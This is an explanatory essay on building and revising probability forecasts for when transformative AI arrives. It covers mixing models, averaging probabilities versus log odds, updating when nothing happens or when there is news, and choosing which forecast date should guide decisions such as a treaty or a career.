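Suppose someone makes a forecast at the end of 2026. Her milestone is AI that can do nearly any remote job as well and as cheaply as a skilled person. She will use the forecast to plan her career, so she makes it an overall one, which accounts for wars, pauses and anything else that might delay or prevent the milestone.

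Next she writes down the scenarios she takes seriously. In her fast model, AI soon does most AI research, and the milestone has a constant hazard rate with a median wait of two years. In her slow model, current methods stall and researchers need new ideas. The hazard rate is again constant, but the median wait is 24 years, which puts the median date at 2050. She finds the two models equally plausible.

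She then sets aside 5% for "never", which includes a catastrophe or a permanent ban, and 15% for the possibility that both models are wrong, leaving 40% for each model. She has no theory about the case where both are wrong, so she spreads its 15% evenly on a logarithmic scale over waits of 1 to 1,000 years. This puts 5% on 1 to 10 years, 5% on 10 to 100 years and 5% on 100 to 1,000 years.

| By the end of | Fast model (40%) | Slow model (40%) | Both wrong (15%) | Overall |
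|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 6% | 10% | 24% |
| 2031 | 82% | 13% | 23% | 42% |
| 2036 | 97% | 25% | 33% | 54% |
| 2050 | almost 100% | 50% | 46% | 67% |
| 2126 | almost 100% | 94% | 67% | 88% |

She gets the overall figure by multiplying each model's probability by its weight and adding the results, and "never" contributes nothing. Her 10% date is September 2027, her median is November 2034 and her 90% date is about 2166.

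The last of these depends almost entirely on the allowances. If she moved five points from "both wrong" to "never", her 90% date would be a thousand years away, while her median would move by less than a year. Adamczewski suggests summarising a forecast by its 20% and 80% dates rather than by its median alone.

It is hard to know how much to allow for being wrong. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's model was too confident about the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI can replace a company's software engineers. The model gave it a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. He would get roughly the same numbers by giving six-sevenths weight to the model and one-seventh to a scenario in which the milestone has no chance of arriving before 2030 and a 20% chance before 2035.

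Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model, moving its median for a superhuman coder from late 2028 to 2030. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate, but by November he expected a harder milestone in 2027. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore cover early dates as well as late ones.

### Why the weights apply to probabilities

An equal mix of the fast and slow models, with no allowances, has a median of about 5.5 years. By then the fast model gives an 85% chance that AI has arrived and the slow model gives 15%, which average to 50%. Averaging the two models' medians instead of using the table would give 13 years, which is too late because the mix already gives a 65% chance by then.

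Averaging medians is a mistake because it gives the slow model's most distant dates too much influence. If the slow model's median were 100 years instead of 24, the average of the medians would rise from 13 years to 51. The mixture's median would rise only from 5.5 years to 8.3, because the fast model, in which AI probably arrives within a few years, still has half the weight.

### Borrowing other people's forecasts

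Most people have no models of their own and would rather combine the views of specialists. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord suggests that simply mixing the three is a reasonable approach.

Mixing means averaging probabilities. The main alternative is to average log odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Averaging the logarithms of these odds and converting back to a probability gives 31%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 42.5%. The difference grows when somebody is nearly certain. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead of 5%, the average of the probabilities falls only to 40%, but the log-odds result falls to 6%.

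Whether that is good depends on why the sceptic is so sure. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average when one forecaster has the right model, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. The fast and slow models above fit that case because they contradict each other. But an expert who has weighed everybody's arguments and still says 0.1% may know something important, and the plain average mostly ignores that expert's forecast.

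Evidence from forecasts with known outcomes favours averaging log odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which the method did very well on real data. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that plain averages tend to be underconfident, meaning too far from 0% and 100%. But these results concern yes-or-no questions, most of which are much easier to check than the date of AGI.

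Averaging log odds is also awkward for a whole distribution. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, and the total is only about 97%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a version that handles all the outcomes together and rescales them to 100%, but its answer depends on how one divides up the future. If the forecasters who give 80% and 5% for arrival by 2030 assign the rest to a single outcome, "later or never", the pooled chance of arrival by 2030 is 31%. Now suppose that outcome is split at 2050. The first forecaster gives 19% to arrival between 2030 and 2050 and 1% to after 2050 or never, while the second gives 45% and 50%. The pooled chance of arrival by 2030 rises to 36%, although neither forecaster has changed their mind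 about 2030. The plain average is 42.5% in both cases.

Averaging probabilities is therefore more practical for a full set of dates, as long as the forecasts concern the same milestone and conditions. Averaging log odds is probably better when careful forecasters have answered a single question. The age of the forecasts also matters. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who had looked at the same developing evidence at different, unknown times. Averaging log odds did better in that simulation because extreme forecasts were more likely to be recent. We know when published AI forecasts were made, so it is simpler to drop the old ones.

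Neither method is right when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. If two people start at 50% and each independently finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, the combined evidence justifies 10%, lower than either estimate. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers, so this problem should rarely matter much for timelines.

### What to do when nothing has happened

Let F(t) be the original forecast's cumulative probability for date t. If AI has not arrived by some earlier date s, the revised probability is

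F(t, given no arrival by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The forecaster removes the probability she had given to dates that have passed and scales up the rest. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* describes a search for a document that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers. After n empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls to two thirds after four drawers and one third after seven. Over those seven drawers, the chance of finding it in the next one rises from 10% to 33%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, call this combination counterintuitive. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will arrive within eight years or never should, with each year that passes without it, become less confident that it is coming at all but more inclined to expect it next year.

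How far the median moves depends on the shape of the distribution.

| Distribution | Median wait today | Median wait after two years without AI | How fast the median date moves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: every date in the next ten years equally likely | 5 years | 4 years | half a year per year |
| Constant hazard rate | 5 years | 5 years | one year per year |
| Heavy-tailed: chance of no AI after t years is 5/(5 + t) | 5 years | 7 years | two years per year |
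| The forecaster's mixture | 7.9 years | 15.4 years | almost five years per year |

With a constant hazard rate, two years without AI don't change the chance that it arrives in the next two, so the remaining wait stays the same and the date moves later by exactly one year per year. A heavy-tailed distribution puts a lot of probability on distant dates, and each year without AI makes those dates more likely. The third row has the same form as Davidson's rule for years of failed research, under which the median date also moves later by two years every year.

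The mixture recedes fastest because two quiet years are evidence against the fast model. Its weight falls from 40% to 26%, while the slow model's rises to 50%. By the end of 2028, the forecaster's median would be May 2044, nearly ten years later than she first thought, without her having made any mistake. (This assumes she learned nothing in those two years except that the milestone had not arrived.)

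A forecaster can work out in advance how far the median should move if nothing happens, then compare that with how far it does move. If it moves later by more than that, the forecaster has also seen other evidence for a later arrival. Keeping the same date, as Kurzweil has, requires evidence for an earlier one. This test is fairer than treating any later date as an embarrassment, as people often do. When Kokotajlo's dates moved later, The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that this and other articles contained substantial errors.

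A longer wait can also make a forecast less precise. AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average reduce its uncertainty about automated coding. But if progress turned out slower than expected, the uncertainty might grow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### What to do when there is news

A coherent forecaster cannot know in advance whether news will raise or lower her probability for a fixed date. Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she expects to give 2036 a higher probability next year, she already has a reason to raise that probability now.

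Suppose an evaluator is about to test whether AI can plan research as well as a typical scientist. The forecaster gives AI a 70% chance of passing if her fast model is right and 20% otherwise, for an overall chance of 40%.

| | Today | AI passes (40% chance) | AI fails (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fast model | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of AI by the end of 2036 | 54% | 75% | 39% |
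| Median | November 2034 | March 2030 | January 2045 |

The first two rows average out to today's figures, apart from rounding, but the weighted average of the medians is early 2039, more than four years later than today's median. The rule applies only to probabilities, so a forecaster can expect her median to move later on average and still be coherent.

The rule also allows more revisions in one direction than in the other. Each quiet month slightly lowers the chance of arrival by 2036, while the arrival itself would raise it to 100% at once. Many small moves in one direction can balance the chance of a single large one in the other. A forecaster should worry about a series of large moves in the same direction, all prompted by news, because that suggests she keeps reacting too little. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who had pushed their dates back during 2025, opened their April 2026 update with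 "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

It helps to decide beforehand which developments would change the distribution. Sarma and colleagues suggest that long timelines would need revising if AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. They don't recommend tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable, and people argued about their significance each time.

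### Which date should guide a decision?

The median is a poor guide to action. According to Ord, as of March 2026 Kokotajlo put a 28% chance on AI matching top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have ignored almost two thirds of the distribution.

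Greg Colbourn argues in *AI Risk timelines* (2026) for using the 10% date instead, meaning the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of existing. Because AGI could lead to human extinction, he thinks the world should treat that date as the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence. Combining several public forecasts, he put it in 2026. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, governments would do far more than they are doing about AI.

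Commenters objected that some of those forecasts concern fairly easy tests, which a system could pass without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that such a system could automate AI research and soon lead to a dangerous one. Other commenters rejected the numbers, and one put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 below 1 in 10,000.

Even if the numbers are right, the 10% threshold is arbitrary. A precaution is worth paying for if the chance of needing it is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The threshold is 10% only if the precaution costs a tenth of that loss. If it costs a quarter, the threshold is 25%, which the forecaster's distribution reaches in February 2029. A cheap measure against extinction would be worth taking long before the 10% date. A treaty is not cheap, though, and may not work, so its supporters have to argue about costs and effectiveness as well as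 dates.

Preparation also takes time. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, negotiations that start now will finish at the end of 2029, by which time the forecaster gives AI a 32% chance of having arrived. This supports Colbourn's urgency, but it also means that his deadline passed before anyone could have met it.

The expected value of a slow project depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives before it pays off. Ord's median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. On the forecaster's distribution it would keep 58%, so it would have to be about 1.7 times as valuable to match a project that pays off at once. The best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can remain the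 best even after this discount. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI.

However, Ord also notes that few people work on AI safety and governance today, so direct work now may count for more than the same work later. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he recommends a portfolio in which each person can specialise in preparing for particular dates, as long as they don't all choose the same ones. He thinks governments pay too little attention to early dates, while people already working on AI risk may pay too little attention to late ones.

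Sarma and colleagues also prefer plans that work across the whole range of dates. A government that hires technical experts and learns to evaluate AI systems will benefit whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For other policies, they choose the timing by subject. Security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments need years to set up the programmes to deliver it.

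They warn against taking the case for early action too far. A small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution, while the harm from bad regulation is easy to miss because nobody can count the research it prevented.

### Can a distribution be too wide?

A minister who hears that AI might arrive next year or in forty years should plan for both, rather than conclude that no one knows anything and carry on as before. Ord compares carrying on to the mistake of a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but plans as if it won't because some experts consider that credible too. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later. The mayor shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, because they may not agree until the volcano erupts.

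The stronger complaint is that a very wide forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. Ord's 80% interval would contain the right answer whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2120. Disagreement among experts is a reason for a wide distribution, but not for ignoring good evidence about which of them is right. If METR's measurements this autumn favour the fast model, a forecaster who keeps her original weights out of modesty is ignoring that evidence.

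But someone who holds a wide distribution is still committed to specific probabilities. The forecaster above says there is a 24% chance of AI that can do nearly any remote job by the end of 2028. At those odds, it would be a mistake to plan as if nothing will change this decade, and also a mistake to spend one's retirement savings. She could bet on her forecast, and if she makes similar forecasts about nearer milestones, other people can check how often she is right.
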